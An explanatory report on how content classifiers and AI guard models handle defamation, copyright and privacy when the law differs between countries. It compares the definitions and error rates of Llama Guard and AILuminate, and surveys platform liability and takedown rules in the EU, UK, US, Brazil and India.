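# Encoding country-specific law in content classifiers used worldwide

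## Why the same content can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another

A content classifier is a program that assigns a text, image or recording to categories such as "allowed" or "defamation", usually with a score for each. Social media companies run classifiers on what people post, and AI companies run them on what people type to a chatbot and what it answers. Many categories describe harms in ordinary language, such as violence or self-harm, but others are legal concepts. Defamation, copyright infringement and violation of privacy all appear in widely used lists of categories, including those of Llama Guard, a family of classifiers from Meta, and AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The definitions of these three depend on the jurisdiction, a territory with its own law, such as a country, a US state or, for some rules, the European Union. But a classifier is usually one model that applies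 the same definition of each category to users everywhere.

### From a definition to a decision

Developers start with a hazard taxonomy, a list of prohibited categories and their definitions. People, or increasingly language models, label examples according to that list, and the developers train the classifier to reproduce the labels. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a current classifier of this kind, with 14 categories, from the AI company Reflection. A panel of language models labelled 60,361 training records under the company's policy. When the developers compared a sample of such labels with the majority view of three human annotators, the two agreed on 88% of user requests and 83% of chatbot answers. Human annotators would therefore dispute roughly one label in seven, and the classifier can add errors of its own.

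The finished classifier gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system acts. Iris flags an item when any of its 14 scores reaches 0.5, though Ovalle and colleagues treat that figure as a starting point and advise users to set their own threshold using a labelled sample of their conversations. A system can also have more than one threshold. The classifier in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), built for chatbots that work in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the "unsafe" score is 0.43 or more. A prompt with a lower score goes to review if the classifier's uncertainty (one minus the probability of the most likely label) is at least 0.45. All other prompts pass.

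A false positive is content that the system flags although the applicable rule permits it, and a false negative is content that it passes although the rule prohibits it. Raising the threshold for flagging generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives. Precision and recall measure this trade-off. Precision is the share of flagged items that are prohibited, and recall is the share of prohibited items that the system flags.

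Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is a poor guide when prohibited content is rare. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) show this in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* with a simple keyword filter run over 1.7 million reader comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, only 58% of which were toxic, and it caught only 33% of the toxic comments. Its accuracy was still nearly 95%, while a filter that removed nothing would have scored about 94%.

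When harmful content is rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can produce mostly mistaken flags. With a threshold that flags at most 5% of safe items, Iris catches 93.2% of harmful answers and 78.6% of harmful requests. If one answer in a hundred were harmful (an invented figure), then in a million answers Iris would catch about 9,300 harmful ones and flag up to 49,500 safe ones. Up to about five in six flags would be mistaken. Actionable defamation may well be rarer than one answer in a hundred, which would make that share higher.

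### Users' posts and chatbots' answers

On a social media platform, classifiers are part of a larger moderation system. *SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fourteen platforms and some two hundred research papers, divides this system into written rules, detection and enforcement. Detection combines classifiers with user reports, human moderators and software that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Enforcement may mean removing an item or taking a milder step, such as adding a warning label or reducing its reach. The platform usually knows which account posted the item and when, and may have a complaint from the person concerned.

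A guard model is a content classifier, usually a language model, that checks users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. Iris scores requests and answers separately, taking earlier turns of the conversation into account. Reflection designed it to review logged conversations afterwards, while other guard models can stop an answer before the user sees it. Iris learned its policy during training. A policy-in-prompt classifier instead takes the written rule as part of its input each time, so an operator can change the rule without retraining, which matters a good deal if the rule varies by country.

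Posts and chatbot output also differ legally, because a post normally has a human author whose knowledge and intentions a court can examine, while a chatbot has no state of mind that the law recognises. For posts by automated accounts, British law focuses on the person who controls the bot. It is much less clear whether that approach makes sense for the operator of a general-purpose chatbot.

### The rule, the facts and the defences

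To decide whether a post is unlawful, a lawyer has to establish what the rule is, whether the facts satisfy it, and whether a defence applies. The rule consists of legal elements, which are conditions that must all hold before anyone has broken the law, such as "the statement is false". A defence is a ground, such as truth, parody or public interest, that makes otherwise unlawful content lawful. Legal systems differ on whether to treat falsity as an element or truth as a defence, and this can determine who has to prove what.

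In the UK, section 192 of the Online Safety Act 2023 (*Providers' judgements about the status of content*) requires an online service to treat content as illegal if it can reasonably infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental elements, and cannot reasonably infer that a defence would succeed. The test applies to both automated systems and human moderators, and is based on the relevant information reasonably available to the company. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, notes in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) that this is a lower bar than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The guidance covers criminal offences, but civil claims for defamation, infringement or invasion of privacy can be divided into elements and defences in much the same way.

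Of the rule, the facts and the defences, a developer can prepare only the rule in advance. Lawyers can research it, write it down and turn it into labelling instructions. The facts are specific to each item, and most can't be found in the item itself, such as whether a statement is true, whether the uploader holds a licence, or whether the person named is a public figure. For example, a record company and a stranger may post identical files of the same recording. Defences mostly add more facts of this kind, such as whether the person consented or whether there was a public interest, and require a judgement about how much weight those facts deserve.

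Intention is even harder to judge. Ofcom gives the example of a threatening message, which may be an offence under Scottish law but is not if the sender was joking with a friend. The regulator concedes that in some cases nobody will ever reach a firm conclusion about what a poster intended. When one user reposts another's message, the company has to treat it as a new item and consider the reposter's state of mind instead of the author's, so the same words may be criminal when one user posts them but not when another does.

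Companies have a way around this, and British law permits it. A company that prohibits more than the criminal law does, and properly enforces the prohibition, meets its duty to take down illegal content without deciding what is illegal. *The Bypass Strategy* (2024) argues that the Act pushes platforms towards rules broad enough that nobody has to assess criminal intent or possible defences. Rules like these, which a company applies worldwide under its terms of service rather than under any country's law, are its house rules. They are much easier to automate, but they also remove lawful speech, and how much they remove depends on the category.

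### Where countries agree and where they do not

Child sexual abuse material is the standard example of content that countries agree to prohibit. *Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review of 196 countries by the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, found that only 10 had no law dealing specifically with it and that 138 met at least four of the centre's five criteria for adequate legislation. The United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026) counts 178 parties to the children's rights protocol that covers it. Facts and defences also matter less here. Intent rarely changes the outcome, and Ofcom treats the material as illegal whoever reposts it.

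Countries still differ on what counts as child sexual abuse material. Of the 48 countries whose laws ICMEC found incomplete, 34 did not define it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares England and Wales with the United States. English law covers non-realistic sexual images of children, including cartoons and drawings. In the United States, the Constitution protects wholly synthetic images unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Obscenity depends on community standards, offensiveness, and serious artistic or other value, which Mai and colleagues point out nobody can determine from the image alone. A company can nevertheless ban all such images worldwide and lose little speech that anyone wants to defend.

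That solution works badly for most other legal categories. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), practitioners say that moderation at scale handles the problems on which there is broad consensus and neglects the rest, because accurate detection needs clear and consistent definitions. Laws also differ within large legal blocs. The EU's Digital Services Act defines illegal content by reference to EU law and the law of any member state, so it brings in 27 national legal systems. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, a study of how users report content under the Act, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) observe that even experts find it difficult to tell illegal content from content that is harmful but lawful. An item is legally contested when competent lawyers or courts disagree about it, or when it is lawful in one jurisdiction and unlawful in another. A broad rule against "defamation"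 or "privacy violation" catches many such items, along with a good deal of accurate reporting.

### A shopkeeper's old conviction

In an invented example, a man went to prison thirteen years ago for handling stolen goods. He served his sentence, moved to another city and now runs a small grocery. A customer finds the judgment in a public court file and posts the man's name, the shop's name and the details of the conviction, all of them accurate.

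In California the shopkeeper would almost certainly lose a privacy claim. The plaintiff in *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004) had pleaded guilty to being an accessory after a murder, served his time and lived quietly for years before a 2001 television documentary told the story and showed his photograph. The trial court dismissed his defamation claim because the gist of the programme was accurate, but let his privacy claim proceed. The Supreme Court of California held that the privacy claim must fail too. It relied on a line of US Supreme Court decisions, beginning in 1975, that bar states from penalising anyone for publishing truthful information from court records open to the public.

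Japan's Supreme Court decided a similar dispute the other way in *Case to seek solatium*, which *Major Judicial Decisions* dates to 8 February 1994. The case arose from a prize-winning non-fiction book about a 1964 trial in Okinawa. The author, who had served on the jury, used one defendant's real name. When the book came out about 12 years after the trial, the man was working for a bus company in Tokyo, where nobody around him knew of his conviction. The court upheld an award of 500,000 yen. It weighed his interest in keeping the conviction undisclosed against the reasons for disclosing it, considering his later life, the historical or social meaning of the case, his importance and influence in society, and whether the book needed his real name. The author had used pseudonyms for the jurors, including himself, which made it hard to argue that the defendant's real name was necessary.

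On that reasoning the shopkeeper would have a good claim in Japan, though not a certain one, because the court was weighing the circumstances of a particular book, and it awarded damages rather than ordering anything removed. The contrast between California and Japan has also changed over time. In 1971 the Supreme Court of California allowed a man to sue a magazine for revealing his part in a truck hijacking 11 years earlier, so a labelling rule drafted in California in 1972 would have been fairly similar to one for Japan. Gates later relied on that 1971 decision without success.

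A classifier that receives only the text of the post has to give it the same score every time, even though its legal status can change with the circumstances. If the shopkeeper is standing for the city council, the Japanese answer probably reverses, since the court accepts disclosure that helps the public judge a candidate's fitness for office. If the customer obtained the details from a sealed file, the Californian precedent no longer settles the matter. If the conviction belongs to another man of the same name, the statement is false and the main question is defamation.

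### Three sources of error

The example makes it possible to separate three ways in which a classifier can reach the wrong legal result.

A classifier that applies the Californian rule will wrongly pass the post when Japanese law governs it, and applying the Japanese rule where Californian law governs will wrongly flag it. Either error can happen even if the classifier interprets the text correctly and has every relevant fact, so a more capable model does not help unless someone also specifies which law to apply.

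Sometimes a classifier has the right rule but lacks a fact the rule depends on. For example, a classifier applying Japanese law may flag a post about a shopkeeper because it has no information that the shopkeeper is a candidate for office. The remedy is to find the fact, ask someone for it, or decide in advance what to assume when it is unavailable.

A classifier can misread the content, for example by taking a sentence about a character in a novel for an accusation against a real shopkeeper, or by missing an accusation made in slang. The language of the content matters a great deal. *Bielik Guard* (2026) found that multilingual guard models wrongly flagged 16 to 17% of Polish prompts in its tests. Each model was measured against its own policy, so differences between policies cannot explain those errors.

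Published test scores mostly measure how often classifiers misread content. Ovalle and colleagues reported Iris's results on public benchmarks both in full and after removing the roughly 16% of items whose original labels conflicted with Reflection's policy. Filtering is a fair way to compare how well models apply one given rule, but it removes the cases in which two rule-makers disagreed about the same text, and those cases matter most for defamation, copyright and privacy.

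## What existing classifiers count as defamation, infringement and privacy violation

A developer who builds on an existing classifier or benchmark also adopts its definitions, which run to a sentence or two for each of the three legal categories. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out version 1.0 of the AILuminate standard, which MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers, uses to grade chatbots. Meta had already trained Llama Guard 3 on an earlier draft of the standard's categories. The definitions for Llama Guard 3 are in Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, and those for Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, are in its developer documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

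| Category | AILuminate v1.0 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation | Same | Same |
| Intellectual property | May violate someone's rights | Same | Violates someone's rights |
| Privacy | Sensitive personal information that is not public and could endanger someone's physical, digital or financial security | Same | Sensitive personal information about private individuals |

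### Defamation

All three definitions count a statement as defamation only if it is verifiably false. AILuminate accepts damaging information about a living person if it appears to be true. Many accusations fall between these two standards because nobody can prove or disprove them. Suppose a chatbot says that a named builder once bribed a planning officer, and no record shows whether he did. The definitions would not count this answer as defamation, because it is not verifiably false. In an English court, the publisher would lose unless it could prove the bribe or had another defence.

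In some countries, truth alone is not a defence to defamation. Article 230 of Japan's Penal Code makes it a crime to damage someone's reputation by publicly alleging facts, whether true or false, with an exception for allegations of public interest that the accused can prove true. The accurate post about the shopkeeper's old conviction passes all three definitions, but in Japan it could be a crime as well as a privacy violation.

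American law, by contrast, protects some false statements that the definitions count as defamation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials cannot win damages for a false statement about their official conduct unless the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A classifier that applied the AILuminate definition to users' posts would flag an honest mistake about a senator's voting record, even though American law protects it.

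The restriction to living people fits English and American law, under which relatives generally cannot sue over defamation of the dead. Japan's penal code also punishes false allegations about dead people, and Germany criminalizes disparaging a dead person's memory. AILuminate permits falsehoods about anyone who has been dead for at least 25 years, implying that it protects people who died more recently. But its definition of an unacceptable answer covers only the living, so annotators have no clear instruction for a false accusation against someone who died ten years ago. Llama Guard's definitions omit the 25-year exemption.

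None of the definitions covers companies. A false report that a restaurant chain poisoned its customers may not name any living person, but under English law the company can sue if the report causes it serious financial loss.

### Intellectual property

The intellectual property definitions contain no usable test for infringement. AILuminate allows answers that describe infringement and prohibits those that "may violate the intellectual property rights of some party". Intellectual property includes copyright, trade marks and patents, whose rules have little in common, and the definition doesn't mention any country's law or any defence. A chatbot that reproduces a chapter of a novel by a French author who died in 1966 may infringe copyright in France, where protection lasts for 70 years after the author's death, but not in China, where it lasts for 50.

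The word "may" makes the rule very broad, since almost any long quotation may infringe somebody's rights. Llama Guard 4's wording omits "may" and prohibits only content that does violate those rights. This is narrower, but the text itself rarely shows who owns it, whether it is licensed or whether an exception applies, so annotators and classifiers can presumably recognise only the obvious cases, such as the full text of a current bestseller.

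### Privacy

AILuminate's privacy definition is the most concrete of the three and probably the furthest from the law. Its examples are home and IP addresses, login credentials, and bank and card details, so it mainly guards against stalking, hacking and fraud. Revealing a medical diagnosis, an affair or an old conviction can do serious harm without exposing anyone to those risks. AILuminate also allows any publicly available information, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether or not it is public.

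For the shopkeeper, this gives the same result everywhere as Californian law, because the information about his conviction comes from a public court file. Under the guidance for annotators, chatbots that share common knowledge should generally have the same latitude as a search engine. In the EU, though, search engines have had to remove some accurate results about people's pasts since 2014.

Llama Guard 4's definition drops the requirements that the information be nonpublic and endanger security, and protects only "private individuals". Meta describes the model as a drop-in replacement for the larger versions of Llama Guard 3, but as worded, the two definitions give different results in ordinary cases. A politician's unpublished home address violates Llama Guard 3's definition but not Llama Guard 4's, since a politician is hardly a private individual. The shopkeeper's conviction doesn't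 violate Llama Guard 3's definition but probably violates Llama Guard 4's.

The models may not closely follow the wording of their definitions. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Llama Guard 2 caught 60.2% of violating examples based on the GDPR, while Llama Guard 4 caught only 3.4%. However, language models wrote those examples, and many GDPR duties concern how organisations handle data rather than what a chatbot discloses. Before upgrading, a developer should test both versions on the same privacy examples.

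Llama Guard 4 also accepts a list of category names without definitions, so the meanings of the categories can drift further. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates Llama Guard's defamation category with "Insult" and its intellectual property category with "Breach of licence agreements". But an insult need not include a false statement of fact, and breaking a licence may be only a breach of contract.

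### The case for a common minimum

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that little of this reflects national law. They write that version 1.0 treats all locales the same and that the standard is "in no way regionalized". A global team wrote the prompts and guidelines in American English, following US cultural norms, and MLCommons held no public comment period.

They argue for this approach because industry, researchers and regulators need a common language for discussing AI safety, and people will adopt a standard only if it is simple. They present the physical and nonphysical hazards, which include all three legal categories, as a minimum for every model in every region and expect some companies to be stricter. Meta gives a related reason for adopting the MLCommons list. Scores are hard to compare when each classifier has its own policy, because a classifier tends to do best on test data labelled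 under a similar policy.

This is a good argument for categories that nearly every country prohibits. But a worldwide minimum for a legal category should contain only what is unlawful everywhere or nearly everywhere. AILuminate's privacy definition comes fairly close, because few legal systems protect the publication of a stranger's bank login. Its defamation definition comes less close, because of the American rule on honest mistakes. "May violate the rights of some party" is nearer to a maximum because, read literally, it covers anything that any country's law might prohibit.

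The draft standard's criteria were more explicit. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gave priority to categories of harm that met at least one of three criteria: the harm was widely and internationally recognised as illegal, for example in the Model Codes for Post-Conflict Criminal Justice; it posed a heightened risk to society; or it posed a heightened risk to individuals. The paper's example of a risk to individuals was the disclosure of sensitive, nonpublic information about private individuals, so privacy qualified whether or not countries agreed on the law.

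Defamation and intellectual property fit these criteria less well. Countries recognize both but disagree on what they include. Vidgen and colleagues' definition of nonviolent crime excludes acts that ordinarily lead only to civil penalties, which in many countries covers much defamation and infringement. They based the categories on international norms rather than each country's laws, and said this approach still needed testing. The draft benchmark had prompts for only seven of its 13 categories, and defamation, intellectual property and privacy were among the six without any. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on all 13 categories.

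AILuminate already classes some hazards as "contextual", meaning that they are harmful in some settings and harmless in others, and a company can switch them off where they do not apply. Only sexual content and specialised advice are in this group. Defamation, intellectual property and privacy seem to be natural candidates for it, with the user's country as part of the context.

MLCommons has since broadened the benchmark, and version 1.1 covers French as well as English, according to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that the Indian organisation Tattle wrote 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and another 1,000 on sex-related crimes, because the main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) describes a project to collect text and images that reflect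 culturally specific hazards from at least six regions of East and South Asia. Better prompts in more languages are useful, but a French prompt that tests the original definition of defamation cannot show whether an answer is lawful in France.

The benchmark remains in use, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) notes that several leading models received "Very Good" or "Good" ratings under standard use. "Good" means a chatbot broke the standard about as often as a reference system based on two of the safest small open models. The score counts only unacceptable answers, not needless refusals, so a chatbot that declined to discuss any living person would score very well on defamation.

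### Llama Guard 3's scores

Meta reports an F1 score of 0.939 for Llama Guard 3 on chatbot answers in English. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (0.947 here) and recall (0.931), so it is high only if both are high. The false positive rate was 0.040, so the classifier flagged about one safe answer in 25.

Results in other languages were more mixed, with F1 ranging from 0.834 for Thai to 0.943 for French. On conversations in which the chatbot calls a search tool, F1 was 0.856 and the false positive rate rose to 0.174, or more than one safe item in six. Meta does not explain the increase. The legal categories may well contribute to it, because search results often contain named people, accusations and quoted text, but an overall rate is not enough to confirm this.

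An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in a legal category such as defamation. If a classifier wrongly flags 40 of the 1,000 safe answers in a test, its false positive rate is 4%, the same as Llama Guard 3's. But if 50 of those answers discuss accusations against real people and the classifier flags 20 of them, its false positive rate is 40% on accusations and about 2% on everything else. A newspaper using the classifier would care far more about the 40% rate.

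Where researchers have measured it, guard models' performance varies widely between categories. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard models against Instagram's rules and found an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. Chatbots' refusal rates also vary by category. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which groups requests by Llama Guard's categories, one chatbot refused 17% of the defamation requests and 92% of those about violent crime.

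Even a separate score for defamation would not measure legal accuracy, because the people or models labelling the test data apply the same definition the classifier learned. If both accept the unprovable claim about the builder's bribe, the test counts the decision as correct.

A table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the chatbots that Llama Guard 3 was built to accompany, comes closest to giving figures by category. It reports how much the classifier reduced the chatbot's violations on English prompts. The classifier can check users' requests, the chatbot's answers, or both.

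| Category | Checking requests | Checking answers | Checking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | −86% | −100% | −100% |
| Intellectual property | −88% | −100% | −100% |
| Privacy | −40% | −60% | −60% |
| False refusals, all categories together | +95% | +25% | +102% |

The table gives the percentage by which Llama Guard 3 reduces violations but not the number of violations, so we can't tell from it whether the filter solves defamation and infringement and does only moderately well on privacy, as the percentages suggest. Stopping six violations out of seven is a reduction of 86%, seven out of eight is 88%, and three out of five is 60%. If the unfiltered chatbot produced so few violations, even a reduction of 100% would mean that the filter caught only a handful of answers.

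Meta also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the chatbot refuses because of each category. It gives only a total, which roughly doubled when both requests and answers were checked. The paper offers the table to help developers decide which categories to switch on, but they also need to know how many legitimate answers each category blocks. The −100% score on defamation doesn't show this, because a filter that blocked every answer containing an accusation would get the same score.

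AILuminate cannot fill this gap because it grades chatbots, not classifiers, and assigns each answer to the category of the prompt that produced it. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt about defamation can produce an answer that contains no defamation but helps someone commit a crime. Their annotators only have to decide whether an answer is unacceptable under any category, not which one.

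### Facts that the classifier does not have

Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and election information may require factual, up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where these categories matter a great deal. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), which describes a much smaller version, repeats the warning. The warning does not cover privacy, although whether an address is already public also depends on facts.

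If a chatbot reports that a mayor was convicted of fraud last week, Llama Guard 3 cannot distinguish an accurate news summary from a fabrication.

Supplying the missing fact helps, but perhaps not enough. In *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs*, celmore25 described giving the previous version a rule against discussing competitors of the bank JP Morgan. When a user asked about Goldman Sachs, the classifier returned "safe". A member of Meta's Llama team replied that the score, the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe", had been 0.020. It rose to 0.148 with a more detailed rule that listed competitors, and to 0.202 with an added note that Goldman Sachs was one and that the conversation therefore broke the rule. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would still have passed the message.

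This was one example with an older model and an unusual category, so it is weak evidence of how a current model would handle a retrieved court record. Even so, a developer who adds a search step should check whether the results change the classifier's decisions. For categories that depend on whether a statement is true, the Meta employee suggested combining the classifier with retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the input.

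### Other guard models

*R-Judge* (2024) lists six categories for the first version of Llama Guard, none of which covers defamation, infringement or privacy violation. It lists eleven for the second version, including privacy and intellectual property but not defamation. *aiXamine* (2025) notes that Llama Guard 3 added defamation. Most other developers have not added a defamation category. The table shows which of the three subjects have their own category in some widely used classifiers.

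| Classifier | Defamation | Intellectual property | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 (Meta, 2024 and 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 (Nvidia, 2025) | No | Copyright, trade marks and plagiarism | Yes |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) | No | Copyright | Personal data |
| Mistral's moderation service (2024) | No | No | Personal data |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation (2024) | No | No | No |
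| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | No | No | No |

Of the three, existing classifiers cover privacy most often, usually narrowly, as personal data such as addresses and account numbers, which a classifier can often recognise from the text alone. Copyright is less common. Nvidia's list includes it among nine finer categories rather than the 12 core ones, according to *Opir* (2026). Defamation is the rarest, probably because it depends so much on facts outside the text.

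A classifier can still flag some content from a category it leaves out. A false accusation in abusive language may count as harassment under OpenAI's categories, while the same accusation in the measured tone of a news report probably would not. This is awkward for defamation, because readers are more likely to believe the measured version.

Some newer guard models let the developer supply the definitions. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a fixed taxonomy can be too strict for adults in a private setting and too lenient for a platform aimed at young people, and introduces Roblox Guard 1.0, which accepts a taxonomy from whoever deploys it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifies content against a policy written in its prompt. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives the larger of its two versions an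 F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation data and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a set of user messages to chatbots. Both datasets concern harms such as hate and toxic language, so the scores don't show how well the model would apply a written rule on defamation or copyright. Developers who use these models must work out which countries' laws to follow before they can supply the legal definitions.

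## Finding out which countries' laws apply and how far a removal must reach

Lawyers need to list every law that binds the service. Besides the laws of the company's home country, those of countries where it has users but no office may also apply. The relevant countries can differ between defamation and copyright, even for the same post.

### What ties a post or a service to a country

Courts and legislators look mainly at where the company is based, which countries' users it targets and where the harm occurs. Suppose the shopkeeper with the old conviction lives in Osaka, the customer who exposed him has moved to Los Angeles, and the platform is a Californian company with a Japanese-language app. The readers and the harm are in Japan. Japan's choice-of-law statute generally applies the law of the place where the victim lives to defamation, and a Japanese court would probably treat a privacy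 claim the same way. A Californian court would probably apply its own law and dismiss the case.

A country can more easily enforce its laws against a company that has offices there, because its courts can seize assets and its regulators have somebody to question. Some laws require companies without a local presence to establish one. King & Spalding's *The Global Content Regulation Landscape* (2025), a law firm's survey, notes that online providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

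The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to any online intermediary with a "substantial connection" to the EU, wherever it is based. An office in the EU is enough, and so is a significant number of users relative to a member state's population. A provider with neither is still covered if it targets a member state, for example by using its language or currency, appearing in its national app store or advertising there. The Act does not apply merely because people in the EU can open the website. The British test is similar, but it can also cover a service with few British users if it poses a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK.

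For defamation, courts often look at where readers saw the statement. In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia let a Melbourne businessman sue an American publisher in Victoria over an article stored on servers in New Jersey, because people in Victoria had downloaded it and his reputation there was at stake. For copyright, a court generally applies the law of each country for which the owner claims protection, so one upload can infringe in France and be lawful in China.

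The EU's Digital Services Act does not settle which country's defamation law governs a post. It leaves the EU's choice-of-law rules unchanged, and the main EU regulation on choice of law excludes defamation and privacy. A platform must handle a German complaint as the Act prescribes, but Germany's own choice-of-law rules determine whether German law governs the post.

No company can research every country's laws in equal depth. It makes sense to start with countries where the company has staff or assets, then move to those where it has many users, taking penalties into account. According to King & Spalding, the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the EU's Act, and £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, under the UK's.

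### "Illegal content" in the EU and the UK

Both laws impose duties concerning "illegal content", but they define it very differently. Under Article 3 of the EU's Act, content is illegal if it breaks EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, whatever the subject of that law. The Act's examples include the unauthorised use of copyright material and the sharing of private images without consent. Civil wrongs count as well as crimes, so a libel under Austrian law is illegal content even if nobody has committed an offence.

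The Act mostly relies on other laws to define what content is illegal. For example, it does not make an eyewitness video of a crime illegal unless another law prohibits recording or sharing it. A classifier that flags every violent video as "illegal in the EU" would therefore mislabel videos that no law prohibits.

In the UK, Ofcom describes illegal content as a new concept that Parliament created with the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Section 59 limits it to content that amounts to a criminal offence under the law of some part of the UK. The Act lists priority offences, including terrorism and child sexual abuse, and adds most other offences whose victims are individuals. From that second group it excludes offences concerning intellectual property, the safety or quality of goods, and services performed by unqualified people, as well as certain consumer protection offences. The original text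 identifies the consumer protection offences by citing regulations from 2008, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2024) cites a 2024 statute. Anyone copying the exclusions into a labelling guide should use the current version.

Ordinary libel falls outside the Online Safety Act because it is a civil wrong. Parliament abolished the crime of defamatory libel in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2009, and Scottish defamation law is civil too. Some defamatory posts still fall within the Act for other reasons. For example, under English law it can be an offence to send a message the sender knows is false, intending to cause someone psychological harm. An honest but mistaken accusation of bribery would not be an offence of this kind, although the person accused might win a libel case.

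Copyright infringement is also outside the Online Safety Act, and privacy violations fall within it only if they are crimes, such as sharing an intimate image without consent. A platform could therefore comply with the Act and still lose a libel, copyright or privacy case in London. A classifier trained on the Act's offences would do little to prevent that.

Section 59 also applies regardless of where the conduct took place. A company must assess a threat posted from Texas as if British criminal law applied to it, though the company's duties cover only how the service operates in the UK and affects users there.

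### When a platform is liable for a user's post

A platform is not always liable for hosting an unlawful post. If a user falsely accuses a builder of bribing a planning officer and the builder emails the platform to complain, the legal effect of that email varies greatly from country to country.

In the United States, a platform usually has no legal duty to remove a user's post after receiving a complaint. Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress enacted in 1996, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally applied this immunity even when the platform had received a complaint. The immunity does not cover intellectual property claims or federal crimes, and copyright has its own notice system.

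In the EU, a host loses its protection from liability if it knows of illegal content and fails to remove it "expeditiously". Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, a notice gives the host that knowledge if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If a builder accused of bribery sends an email that simply denies the accusation, it probably fails this test, since the platform cannot tell who is right. If he attached a court judgment in his favour, the email would probably pass.

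A host does not lose its protection in the EU merely by running a classifier, because Article 7 covers voluntary searches carried out in good faith. But the host can learn of unlawful content through those searches. If a reviewer confirms that a flagged post is unlawful and then leaves it online, the host would struggle to argue that it didn't know.

In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled eight to three that Article 19 of the country's 2014 internet law was partly unconstitutional because it gave fundamental rights too little protection. Under that article, a platform had generally been liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order. Until Congress legislates, a platform can be liable for most unlawful posts if it ignores a notice. The court presumed liability for paid advertisements and bot networks. It also ruled that platforms must act against especially serious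 content, such as incitement to terrorism, and are liable for systemic failures to do so.

For defamation, however, the Brazilian court kept the court-order requirement, though platforms may still remove posts on notice. The builder's email would therefore not create liability. Once a court has found a statement defamatory, platforms must remove identical copies after a notice, without a new order for each one. Software can do this fairly well because a judge has already established the facts and it only has to find matching copies.

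Indian law sets the shortest deadline of the four. *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), by the Indian law firm JSA, reports that the government cut the time for complying with certain takedown directions from 36 hours to three, effective 20 February 2026. The three-hour rule covers defamation and contempt of court (SCC Online, 2026). The three hours start when the platform receives a court order or government notice, according to the law firm Freshfields, so the builder's email would not start them. The email would be a user grievance, which the platform now has seven days to resolve, down from 15.

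Three hours is rarely enough for a lawyer to assess an accusation. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Cross-border Content Moderation* (2021), a guide by experts from governments, companies and civil society, warns that faster decisions carry a greater risk of error. A company can check in that time whether the notice is valid, which it may not be. Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports a case in which a police superintendent had Facebook block a news company's page in India. On 5 October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court set aside the 21 August order because only an officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general could issue it. The court also held that the user must receive a copy.

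Two months later, the Indian government asked platforms to share takedown notices with affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) distinguishes from notices under Section 79. In September, the Bombay High Court indefinitely postponed a comedian's constitutional challenge to the government's portal for sending notices, according to Benwal's *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026). A company has to follow the three-hour rule in the meantime, but the rule may change.

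All these protections concern material that users supply. Courts have not settled how far a chatbot's operator can rely on them for answers its own model generates. India's 2026 rules also apply directly to tools that generate realistic images, audio or video, and require their operators to use technical measures against unlawful output, including material that invades someone's privacy. JSA thinks text-only answers probably fall outside these provisions unless they produce a false document or electronic record.

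### Local and worldwide removal

If a post breaks the law in one country, a platform can withhold it from users there or remove it for everyone. The two best-known cases on how far a removal must reach both involve Google, and the courts reached different conclusions.

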